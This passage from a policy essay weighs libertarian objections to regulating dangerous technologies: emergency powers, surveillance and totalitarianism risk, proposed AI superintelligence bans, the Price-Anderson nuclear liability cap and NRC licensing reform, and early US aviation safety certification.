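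One American emergency power has lasted more than a century. In 1917, during the First World War, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control certain financial transactions. In March 1933, with the country at peace but its banks collapsing, President Franklin Roosevelt cited the law to close every bank in the United States. Congress approved this three days later and extended the power to any national emergency a president declared. Roosevelt then used it to make Americans hand in most of their gold.

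President Truman declared another emergency in 1950 because of the Korean War. It remained in effect after the fighting stopped in 1953, and President Johnson relied on it in 1968 to limit American investment abroad. Congress restricted the 1917 law to wartime in 1977, but it let existing uses continue, including the embargo on Cuba. It also passed a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gave presidents similar but narrower powers in peacetime emergencies. President Carter first used this law in 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. Presidents have kept renewing that emergency even though the hostages came home in 1981.

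In 2025 President Trump used the 1977 law to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise tariffs, but presidents kept the other powers it gave them. Presidents had thus used a measure against wartime enemies to close banks, take gold, limit investment and, for about a year, tax imports.

This history supports Higgs's main claim, but it also shows that Congress and the courts can take some power back. Governments give up other emergency powers almost entirely. The United States ended its wartime rationing and most of its price controls within two years of the end of the Second World War. Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, cites Covid-19 as evidence that emergency measures become long-term policy and that governments rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly. He expects the same from AI oversight.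 But most democracies lifted their lockdowns and travel bans, so the pandemic only partly supports his warning.

An expiry date may not stop emergency powers from outlasting the emergency. American national emergencies expire after a year, but a president can renew one by publishing a notice, and Congress can end it only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. A power that lapsed unless Congress voted to keep it would be much harder to prolong.

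By December 2026, people in the AI debate had begun to speak of an emergency. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Sanders would demand a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and said his declaration would accomplish nothing beyond rhetoric. That is legally correct, because a senator's speech creates no emergency powers, but Higgs's theory begins with this kind of public demand for action.

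Higgs also argued that businesses stop investing when they can't predict what the government will do to their property. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* extends this to AI, arguing that innovation stops when the government insists on taking part in every technical decision. For most technologies this is an objection to government, but someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might consider this effect a benefit, at least for the most dangerous projects.

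The ratchet also gives libertarians a reason to prevent disasters. If an engineered virus killed a million people, frightened voters would probably accept far wider government powers than any laboratory licence would have required. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. A modest rule might therefore leave the state smaller in the long run, but only if it prevents a catastrophe and stays modest.

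### A tyranny that nobody could overthrow

The strongest version of the argument concerns the kind of state needed to stop every dangerous project. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Cities in that world could hardly survive if even a few people in each million wanted to destroy them.

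He hypothesises that technological progress will eventually produce such an invention, and that it will very probably devastate civilisation unless civilisation changes how it governs itself. States would need to become much better at stopping individuals before they act, and the world would need to become much better at stopping states. To show what this might involve, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers would examine the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour.

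Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommended this. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author quotes him as writing that a general defence against black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance." Other participants point out that he also discussed the dangers of surveillance and presented its benefits as only one consideration. Bostrom called those benefits a considerable reason in favour of surveillance, one whose strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, but he did not propose building a surveillance state.

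The essay argues that even this limited claim is wrong. Cheap vaccines, protective equipment or drugs might stop an engineered plague without anyone watching the whole population. And a government with total surveillance might not use it to prevent plagues. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country has them, because they benefit a small, politically active group. A surveillance state might even create a plague if that helped it keep power. This fear has some basis, since governments have run secret biological weapons programmes.

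One participant replied that inventing a defence doesn't make people safe until they have it. An attacker might need to release a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. The participant also suggested that strong surveillance of a few especially dangerous activities might be enough, and only while the danger was unusually high. That would threaten freedom far less than cameras around everyone's neck, but anyone who accepts Higgs's account will doubt that the surveillance would be temporary.

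The economist Bryan Caplan tried to estimate the danger of tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In an extract on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The harm could be enormous, since totalitarian regimes that lasted only decades killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

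Caplan argues that a totalitarian state survives its dictator's death only if its next leaders still believe in the system. As he explained on Econlib (2005), such a state has to let its future leaders see something of the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals. But what they see may destroy their faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep everyone ignorant of any alternative. Technology could help it too. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes his own suggestion that a regime might defend itself with genetic testing instead of searching for sceptical thoughts.

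He therefore warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat." He based this partly on the twentieth century, when countries that waged "total war" on poverty often starved while many that did nothing grew rich. But, as with Wildavsky's trials, people can learn such lessons only from problems they survived.

Caplan's warning also applies much more to a world government than to a national licence for laboratories. Under national licensing, independent countries could still compete, learn from one another's mistakes and take in refugees. A treaty with inspections would fall in between. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, points out that bodies set up to monitor powerful technologies could centralise power that tyrants might then seize, though it considers this not particularly likely.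 A reader commenting on Caplan's 2008 post made a similar point about scale, noting that people worried about asteroids were asking for only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers.

Caplan doesn't think coercion is always wrong. In an interview published by the Cato Institute, he accepted that stopping an asteroid and saving a lot of lives would be "a very convincing exception." He treats libertarianism as a presumption that others can overcome by showing a high probability of doing great good. His 5 per cent estimate doesn't show whether a particular rule meets that test, because it is the total chance of lasting tyranny, not the amount the rule would add.

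*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a blog discussion of the book, includes a similar dispute. One passage suggested that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but may be better at handling the ones they take seriously. A reader objected that this knowledge is useless and dangerous because such regimes are themselves continuous disasters. The reply was that people should carefully check would-be totalitarians' claims of coming disaster instead of relying on a general fear of other forms of government.

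Peter Thiel, a technology investor, described the fear of world government in religious terms in a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025. He argued that the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and offering peace and safety. Thiel didn't deny that modern weapons and AI could be dangerous, but he thought people were paying too little attention to the tyrant who would promise to save them. Apart from the prophecy, his argument is close to Caplan's, which is that free people could accept a world government out of fear.

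New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* observes that Thiel's investments in companies such as Palantir and OpenAI make it easy to dismiss his warnings about overregulation, but concludes that people should take the question seriously anyway. Palantir, which he co-founded, sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, so governments can evidently acquire powerful surveillance tools without any law to prevent an apocalypse.

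A dispute between Anthropic and the American government shows this more clearly. Dean Ball described it in Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In 2024 the company and the Defense Department agreed on a contract that restricted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and kill people without human involvement. The department later decided the restrictions were too burdensome. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the department cancelled the company's work and labelled its AI a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies such as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

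Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) supported Anthropic's warning about surveillance but opposed slowing AI through regulation or putting the government in control of it. It called for developers to build respect for liberty into the models. The dispute is good evidence that a government may seek dangerous uses of AI, but the department was acting as a customer, not as a safety regulator, so blocking safety laws would not have stopped it.

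### How large a risk of dictatorship is worth taking?

In Drake Thomas's example, regulation makes extinction less likely but dictatorship more likely. The chance of a good outcome is

G = p(1 – d)

Here p is the chance that people can control the AI, and d is the chance that a dictatorship follows if they can. Thomas supposed that intervention would raise p from 10 to 20 per cent but make d 75 per cent, which cuts the chance of a good outcome to 5 per cent. The result depends heavily on d:

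| Chance of dictatorship if people control the AI | Good outcomes with intervention | Good outcomes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

So intervention breaks even when the chance of dictatorship is 50 per cent. If it were more effective and raised the chance of controllable AI to 40 per cent, it would break even at 75 per cent.

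The example assumes that no dictatorship can arise without intervention. Suppose instead that a company or government would use controllable AI to seize power in 30 per cent of cases anyway. The chance of a good outcome without intervention would then fall from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, and intervention would be worthwhile as long as the chance of dictatorship stayed below 65 per cent.

It also counts only good outcomes, so it treats a dictatorship as being as bad as extinction. Some people would consider a dictatorship less bad, since it leaves people alive and might one day fall. With Thomas's original figures, intervention produces a dictatorship 15 per cent of the time. If life under it were worth at least a third as much as a good outcome, those cases would make up for the 5-point drop in the chance of a good outcome, and intervention would be justified. For someone who thinks permanent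 tyranny is worse than extinction, the case for intervention would be weaker. If tyranny were as far below extinction in value as a good outcome is above it, the break-even chance of dictatorship would fall from 50 to 25 per cent.

Nobody can measure these numbers, but the calculation shows that it is not enough for an opponent of regulation to claim that regulation might lead to tyranny.

### Is the danger unreal, or is the remedy worse?

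In September 2026, several Anthropic and OpenAI employees warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and politicians responded by calling for a pause. In reply, some libertarian writers disputed the danger, so better evidence of it could change their minds. Others doubted that regulation was the right remedy, and would need to see that a regulator could work without abusing its power.

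In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Cato's Jennifer Huddleston (2026) rejected forecasts of doom. She accepted that there were risks to balance, but thought people had found better ways to deal with them than shutting down innovation. Earlier that year, in *The AI Future*, a commentary on Cato's website, Frazier (2026) had rejected the extremes of both doom and endless prosperity. He recommended "iterative governance," in which rules develop step by step and respect people's rights.

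Petti argued both points in Reason. He questioned whether AI could beat people at all kinds of tasks, whether a self-improving AI would escape control, and whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human resistance. He then argued that the proposed remedy would be tyrannical, citing AI 2027, a pair of scenarios by AI safety researchers. In the hopeful scenario, the American government puts all the AI companies under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti found even this scenario dystopian, and his objection would still matter if he were wrong about what AI can do.

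In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden began with failed predictions, such as the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. He argued that AI companies could regulate themselves, though he didn't claim to know whether the industry was right about the danger. He pointed out that the companies already employed safety experts and had caught foreign adversaries trying to use AI to build weapons. But failed prophecies are a poor guide to a different danger with different evidence. And if companies would write public rules to suit themselves, as the theory of capture predicts, they have the same reason to write weak rules when they regulate themselves.

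Thierer called the public mood an "intense panic," but his argument from Hayek is about the remedy. It would apply even if the danger were real, because officials who were right to worry would still lack the knowledge they needed.

These writers were opposing a specific bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would forbid AI systems that surpass human intelligence, threaten governments or evade human control. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* explains that the bill would also pause advanced AI until a new Cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty."

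*Bern notice* is unusual in taking the danger seriously while opposing the bill. It warns that letting one agency decide which systems could proceed and what developers had to remove would invite political abuse. It also cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 as a reason to doubt the federal government's competence, but admits that running a postal network is very different from regulating AI.

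In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the bill, as worded, would ban traits that its sponsors said were already present in AI systems in use. Supporters could respond with a better definition, but this is the kind of error that Thierer's argument predicts when legislators try to describe a technology that doesn't exist yet.

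The Cato writer Rikki Schlott worried more about the speed of the process than about the details of one bill. Schlott moderated a conversation between the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark, who is much more afraid of AI than Etzioni is. Etzioni said he was terrified that politicians would exploit public fear of something nobody understood. "I worry more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence," he said. Both men still thought that AI needed some regulation.

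### Can a bad government still slow something down?

A supporter of regulation can accept much of this criticism and reply that the state can still be useful, because slowing an industry takes far less skill than directing it well. Broughel complained that regulation may have delayed golden rice by up to ten years. If officials can do that by accident, they can probably delay a dangerous machine too. This reply works best against the knowledge problem and the weaker forms of capture. It doesn't answer the fear of permanent tyranny, because an incompetent government can still be cruel.

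If a law paused the training of very large models but let other research continue, companies might make rapid progress as soon as the law expired, because they would have spent the pause finding better methods and buying more chips. A law in one country could also send the work elsewhere, and Hyden expected China to overtake the United States if Sanders's bill passed.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which a frightened American government closes the leading AI companies and bans most large groups of connected chips. Researchers move to India and Australia, while China and other countries continue developing AI. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but more of the work takes place in countries that care less about safety. Most of the safety research done in America during the delay proves useless, because it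 used systems too weak to resemble the dangerous ones. The outcome would be different if foreign researchers depended on American chips and money, or if their governments were also frightened enough to stop them.

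## Nuclear power: a liability cap and a licensing regime

Governments have regulated civil nuclear power for more than seventy years, so the American record is a useful test of these arguments. Companies need a federal licence to build or run a reactor, and since 1957 Congress has limited what they must pay after an accident. Some libertarians argue that the limit hides the danger from investors and so encourages too much nuclear power. Others argue that licensing has made a safe technology too expensive to build.

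### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it expected nuclear power to be a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead let private companies build, own and operate reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, a group of companies then built an experimental plant, but the possible cost of an accident hindered further investment. Industry representatives told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would have to withdraw unless a law limited their liability.

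These statements are compatible, even though insurance against an extremely unlikely event should be cheap. In the 1950s insurers had few reactors to cover and little experience of accidents, and a single claim could have exceeded their reserves. R Street (2019) calls nuclear power's safety record excellent but attributes insurers' difficulty in covering it to the scale of the damage a meltdown could do.

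Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor owner had to buy as much liability insurance as the private market would sell, then about $60 million. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million.

Later amendments shifted most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1966 Congress required companies to give up their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it required every reactor owner to pay up to $5 million after an accident at any reactor. By 1978 these payments would have supplied $315 million of the $560 million, private insurance $140 million and the government $105 million.

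The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures for large reactors:

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Retrospective payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.8 billion |
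| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Owners make the retrospective payments only after an accident, and the law limits them to $24.7 million per reactor each year. Victims of a very large accident might therefore wait more than six years for all the money. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above the cap, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to cover reactors licensed through 2065.

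No American accident has come close to the cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts payments after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island at about $71 million, all covered by private insurance. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

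### Duke Power

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour organisation and forty people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued the builder, Duke Power, and the federal regulator. The trial judge struck down the liability cap in 1977. He held that it allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally made a few citizens bear the cost of accidents, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977).

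A rights-based libertarian could agree with much of this case. The judge found that Duke probably couldn't have finished and run the plants without the Act. On the residents' account, Congress therefore made the danger possible and then limited what they could recover if it harmed them. The judge also counted their reasonable fear of radiation as a present harm, much as Nozick counted the fear of people nobody had yet attacked.

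The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978. It treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, so the residents had to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The Court accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but it upheld the $560 million cap because experts thought greater damage extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to take whatever action it considered necessary if such damage occurred.

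The Court also thought victims might recover less without the Act. A utility with unlimited liability could still run out of money, and the first people to win their cases would take whatever it had. The Court answered the charge that the cap encouraged carelessness by saying that the licensing process was as rigorous as before and that an accident could bankrupt the utility anyway. It left open whether the residents could claim compensation from the government for a taking of their property.

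### Is the cap a subsidy?

After Three Mile Island, Reason's *Who Should Pay for Nuclear Accidents?* argued that nobody could tell whether nuclear power was economically feasible while the liability cap remained. If a reactor's owner doesn't pay for the risk the reactor imposes, its electricity looks cheaper than it is, and investors may choose nuclear power over a safer source.

The economist Anthony Heyes developed this charge in an article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute (2002). Some defenders of the Act had argued that it was not a subsidy because the government had never had to pay for an accident above the limit. Heyes answered that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would gain whether or not he crashed. In response to the argument that nobody would invest in reactors without the cap, he wrote that this might be true, but the government still needed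 to show that reactors were worth having.

He was much less certain about the size of the subsidy. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated it in 1990 from the premiums owners paid for their limited cover. Their figures ranged up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes then found an error in the calculation, and correcting it reduced the estimate to about a tenth.

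Heyes trusted neither result, though one was his own. The method assumes that insurers know the real chance of a huge accident and have set today's premiums accordingly. He thought everyone was equally ignorant of that chance. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The top of that range is hard to believe. A large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would come to $2.4 billion per reactor, or nearly $250 billion a year for the 103 reactors then covered. That would equal the expected losses if the country had more than two $100 billion accidents every year. At 0.5 cents, the total would be about $4 billion a year, equal to one such accident every 24 years. Insurers would charge more than the expected loss because they'd need enormous reserves, but probably not enough more to justify 30 cents.

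The published estimates are lower still. The $33 million comes to about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the corrected figure to about 0.04 cents. Heyes also wrote that his analysis with Liston-Heyes suggested 2 to 3 cents, which matches neither number. The cap is certainly worth something to reactor owners, but nobody has shown that its value determines whether nuclear power is competitive.

The size of the subsidy also depends on what would happen without the Act. Suppose a company worth $10 billion owns one reactor, and an accident there does $100 billion of damage. Without the Act, victims could collect at most the company's $10 billion plus any insurance it had bought. With the Act, they would share about $16.3 billion, most of it from other reactor owners. The company would lose the reactor but owe only about $166 million beyond its insurance. Victims would probably receive more under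 the Act, while the company would have less to lose.

Repealing the cap wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since the company still couldn't pay $100 billion. The law would also have to require full insurance to charge the company for the whole risk, and no insurer has been willing to sell that. If a government was determined to help the industry, Heyes preferred that it give a fixed sum of cash, which wouldn't change the industry's incentives to operate safely.

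Free-market economists have disagreed about what should replace those incentives. In a 2005 exchange on Econlib, one blogger thought that a regulatory agency could probably balance a power plant's private and social costs better than the courts could. The economist Lynne Kiesling thought the Act distorted energy markets and doubted that an authority under political pressure could assess the risks well.

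### Did regulation price out a safe technology?

Other critics of government make almost the opposite complaint, that regulators have prevented the spread of one of the safest sources of energy and that people have died from the smoke of coal plants that reactors could have replaced.

The record on deaths supports part of this. Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Its figure is about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution, and about 3 for natural gas. The nuclear figure depends on how many later cancers one attributes to Chernobyl, but even if it were ten times higher, it would still be well below the figure for gas.

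These averages show that nuclear power has been safe under strict regulation, but not how safe it would have been without the rules. A few decades of operation may also be too short to reveal how often the worst accidents happen. The averages do show that a regulator can cause deaths by making nuclear power so expensive that people burn coal instead. Broughel made the same argument about golden rice.

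The evidence on cost is less clear. Only two American reactors authorised after 1978 had entered commercial operation by 2025, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. Kemp and Van Doren (2022), writing for Cato, blame the troubles of such projects on heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement. They calculate that, at these construction costs, nuclear power could compete with coal with a reasonable carbon tax. To compete with the most efficient gas plants, it would need a tax of more than $200 per metric ton of carbon dioxide, far above what most experts recommend.

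In a statistical study of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978, Cohen (1979) found that public participation in licensing cases had a major effect on the plants' costs. She attributed this to regulators' inability to settle certain disputes about how much risk society should accept. Nozick had found no principled answer to that question either, and a utility with a half-built reactor has to pay interest while regulators try to settle it.

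### As low as reasonably achievable

The fiercest dispute is over radiation rules. American rules limit the dose a nuclear plant may give a member of the public to 100 millirem a year. For about fifty years they have also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), so an operator already below the limit must keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce exposure.

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe:

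extra risk = k × dose

Here k is the extra risk from one unit of radiation. If 100 millirem gives a person a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer, then under the model one millirem gives a 1 in 2 million chance. That is negligible for one person, but if 10 million people each received one millirem, the model would predict five deaths. As Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, scientists struggle to test the model at low doses because they can't easily separate cancers caused by radiation from all the others.

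Critics object that the word "reasonably" sets no clear limit on how much protection an operator must add. Suppose a plant could spend $2 million on extra shielding that, under the model, would prevent one hundredth of a death. That is $200 million for each life saved, nearly 30 times the value Posner used. The engineer Jack Devanney argues that ALARA also prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap, because whenever a plant saves money, regulators can say it can now afford more protection.

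Defenders of the rule accept that it is vague but worry that the institutions it regulates can interpret it for themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People’s Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* says that "reasonably achievable" has no legal definition, which often lets them do so.

If the linear model is right, even a reactor's normal releases give some neighbours a tiny chance of cancer. This is also a difficulty for rights-based libertarians such as Block, who could accept nuclear power on the grounds that a reactor that works properly, unlike the nuclear weapons Rothbard condemned, kills nobody. A fixed dose limit would be clearer for companies than ALARA, but it would still let them expose strangers to that risk without consent.

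### The reform order of 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order criticised the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the remotest risks while ignoring the cost of doing so. It noted that regulators had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. It also objected that charging applicants by the hour gave the NRC a reason to take longer.

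The order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA and the linear model. It also called for staff cuts, a smaller role for the independent advisory committee on reactor safety, and faster approval of designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested. The NRC was to finish revising its rules by 23 November 2026.

Many libertarians would welcome faster decisions, but the order was also an industrial policy. It set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the regulator to help promote the industry. A libertarian who wants investors to choose between energy sources has no more reason to support a federal target for reactors than one for wind farms.

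The radiation rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 did not go as far as the order had suggested. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency found too little scientific evidence for a dose below which radiation is completely safe, and kept the linear model. But it proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach," in which operators would take stronger precautions as doses approached the limits.

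The industry had long complained that ALARA was costly and uncertain, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the proposed change would expose workers and the public to more radiation just to save the industry money. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) that maximum doses would stay the same and that he expected no major changes at existing plants. If he is right, the rule was probably not a heavy burden on those plants, though it may still have made new designs more expensive.

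In July the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A final rule in October let applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. On 3 November the agency published strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, the kind of proceeding whose cost Cohen had measured. The agency dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

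The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a further rule would end the safety committee's regular reviews of NRC research and its routine reviews of licence renewals. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws serious objections. The committee's chairman supported the change.

Critics doubt that the NRC can work faster and still check designs properly. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows." The NRC says it will still review every application independently. Supporters of the new data rule included the reactor company Valar Atomics. It had tested a reactor under an Energy Department programme and could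 benefit from the faster route, which suggests that Yandle's bootleggers can gain from looser rules as well as tighter ones.

The early results have impressed supporters. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new small reactor designs that had achieved a sustained chain reaction by November 2026. Four private companies had done so by 4 July, one of them about ten months after breaking ground. They used Energy Department authorisation instead of an NRC licence, so the results suggest a different process can be much faster. But the reactors were experimental, and none had yet been shown to supply power reliably or cheaply. The Energy Department also reviewed their safety in several stages, so this was not a test of building reactors without prior regulation.

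### Both charges can be true

Policy can make one of a reactor's costs too low and another too high. Suppose the true cost of its electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 1 cent for the risk to strangers. If the liability cap removes that 1 cent from the owner's bill and unnecessary rules add 3 cents, the owner pays 12. Nuclear power would then be both subsidised and overpriced. Repealing only the cap would raise the owner's cost to 13 cents, further from the true cost, while repealing only the unnecessary rules would lower it to 9.

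The figures are invented, but AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, makes both charges about the real industry. It argues that the cap played a key part in creating the industry and that subsidies encouraged companies to build larger plants in too many designs. Activist regulation, it says, then added to delays and cost overruns. It also blames state rules that let utilities recover their investments from customers, which acted as insurance for risky projects.

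The example assumes that repealing the rules would leave the risk at 1 cent. If some of the supposedly unnecessary rules were preventing accidents, repealing them would raise the risk, and the owner would pay little of the increase because of the cap. Heyes warned that the cap leaves the NRC responsible for stopping owners from cutting corners, and he was sceptical of regulators. The Supreme Court also relied on strict licensing when it upheld the cap.

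Congress has since extended the cap to 2065, and the NRC then began to loosen its licensing process. A libertarian who puts more trust in liability than in officials should want companies to accept more liability in return for lighter rules. But total liability for a licensed reactor below 100 megawatts is still only $560 million, the same as in 1957, although prices have risen more than tenfold. The owner has to buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay the rest.

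### What a reactor shares with technologies that can be copied

Like a virus laboratory or an advanced AI system, a nuclear reactor could do far more damage than its owner can pay for. But a reactor is expensive to build, it stays in one place where inspectors can visit it, and its owner would be easy to identify after an accident.

The retrospective payments depend on the government knowing who owns all 95 reactors, and on most of those owners being able to raise the money by selling electricity after a regional accident. Someone who copies a genetic sequence or an AI model may never appear on any list. Members of a similar pool for these technologies would then have to pay for the mistakes of people they had never heard of, and a pandemic might ruin all of them at once.

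Licensing has a similar weakness. A government can inspect a few expensive facilities much as it inspects reactors, but once people can cheaply copy what those facilities produce, it would need surveillance closer to Bostrom's panopticon.

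## Aviation: safety rules that survived deregulation

Commercial nuclear power has needed a federal licence from the start, so its history can't show how private safety checks would have worked alone. Aviation offers some evidence, because Americans flew aeroplanes for more than twenty years before Congress regulated them. In 1978, Congress stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept the safety rules, which makes it easier to judge economic and safety regulation separately.

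### Private certification in the 1920s

In 1909 the Aero Club of America, a society of wealthy enthusiasts, began licensing aeroplane pilots who could make three supervised solo flights. In *Chaos in the Air?*, Watner argues that flying never needed the state and reports that 3,544 people held the club's certificate by 1919. But some pilots never applied, and the club could punish reckless pilots only by barring them from its contests and record attempts.

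Insurers had more at stake because they paid for the crashes. They had relied on pilots' own statements, and many pilots exaggerated their flying hours or left out accidents. In 1920 an association of insurers turned to Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a testing company that had already helped them classify the risks of cars. From July 1921 the association's members would insure an aircraft only if UL had registered it.

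UL's *Safety Takes Flight* describes the checks on pilots and planes. A pilot had to give a full flight history, pass a medical examination and name two referees, and UL suspended his registration after any crash. Before a plane could get an airworthiness certificate, a UL engineer inspected it, filled in a 17-page report and watched a pilot fly it, staying on the ground for his own safety.

Hardly anyone used the service. Between 1921 and 1925 UL registered 44 planes, certified 11 as airworthy and registered 47 pilots. The country had about 1,200 civil pilots in 1921. Insurers could refuse to cover an unregistered plane, but nobody had to buy insurance. Someone could buy a war-surplus training plane for about $300 and earn a living by selling short rides from farmers' fields. If the law had required pilots to carry liability insurance, many more would have needed UL's approval. But insurers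 might not have offered enough cover, since the association's members lost heavily on claims and it disbanded in 1926.

### Why the industry asked for federal rules

By 1923 UL's staff could see that aviation could grow only if the government managed it. Pilots needed marked airways and uniform traffic rules, but states and towns were writing their own rules. Connecticut licensed aircraft, Los Angeles County licensed pilots, and New York City banned flying below 2,000 feet. Courts hadn't settled whether a flight over someone's land was trespass, so an airline couldn't be sure whose permission it needed.

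Manufacturers and airlines lobbied for a federal law, while the public showed little interest. Boeing's *Cleared for takeoff* (2025) says government committees had decided that aviation would not reach its full potential without safety standards. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation today, writes in *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* that the act made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, but also for fostering air commerce.

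Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists fits this history fairly well. William MacCracken, who had campaigned for the law on behalf of a flyers' association, took charge of the new system. His inspectors began condemning the old military planes that stunt flyers used, which helped established companies persuade the public that flying was respectable. Condemning these planes probably made passengers safer too. The Post Office's air mail service already had the best safety record of its time. It examined its pilots regularly, overhauled its planes and employed 15 ground staff for every pilot.

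Watner objects that officials knew nothing about safety that private people didn't, and that the Act made taxpayers who never flew pay for other people's protection. He concedes that the government may have made flying safer sooner, though he doubts it. He is right about the knowledge, since the department hired its inspectors from the industry and UL already knew what to check in 1921. But most pilots could ignore UL, and federal licensing solved that problem. Watner also quotes a critic of the Act who said that if a man wanted to kill himself flying, people should let him. That argument works for someone flying alone over the sea, but not for a passenger who can't judge the engine or a family in the house below.

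### Certificates, licences and investigations

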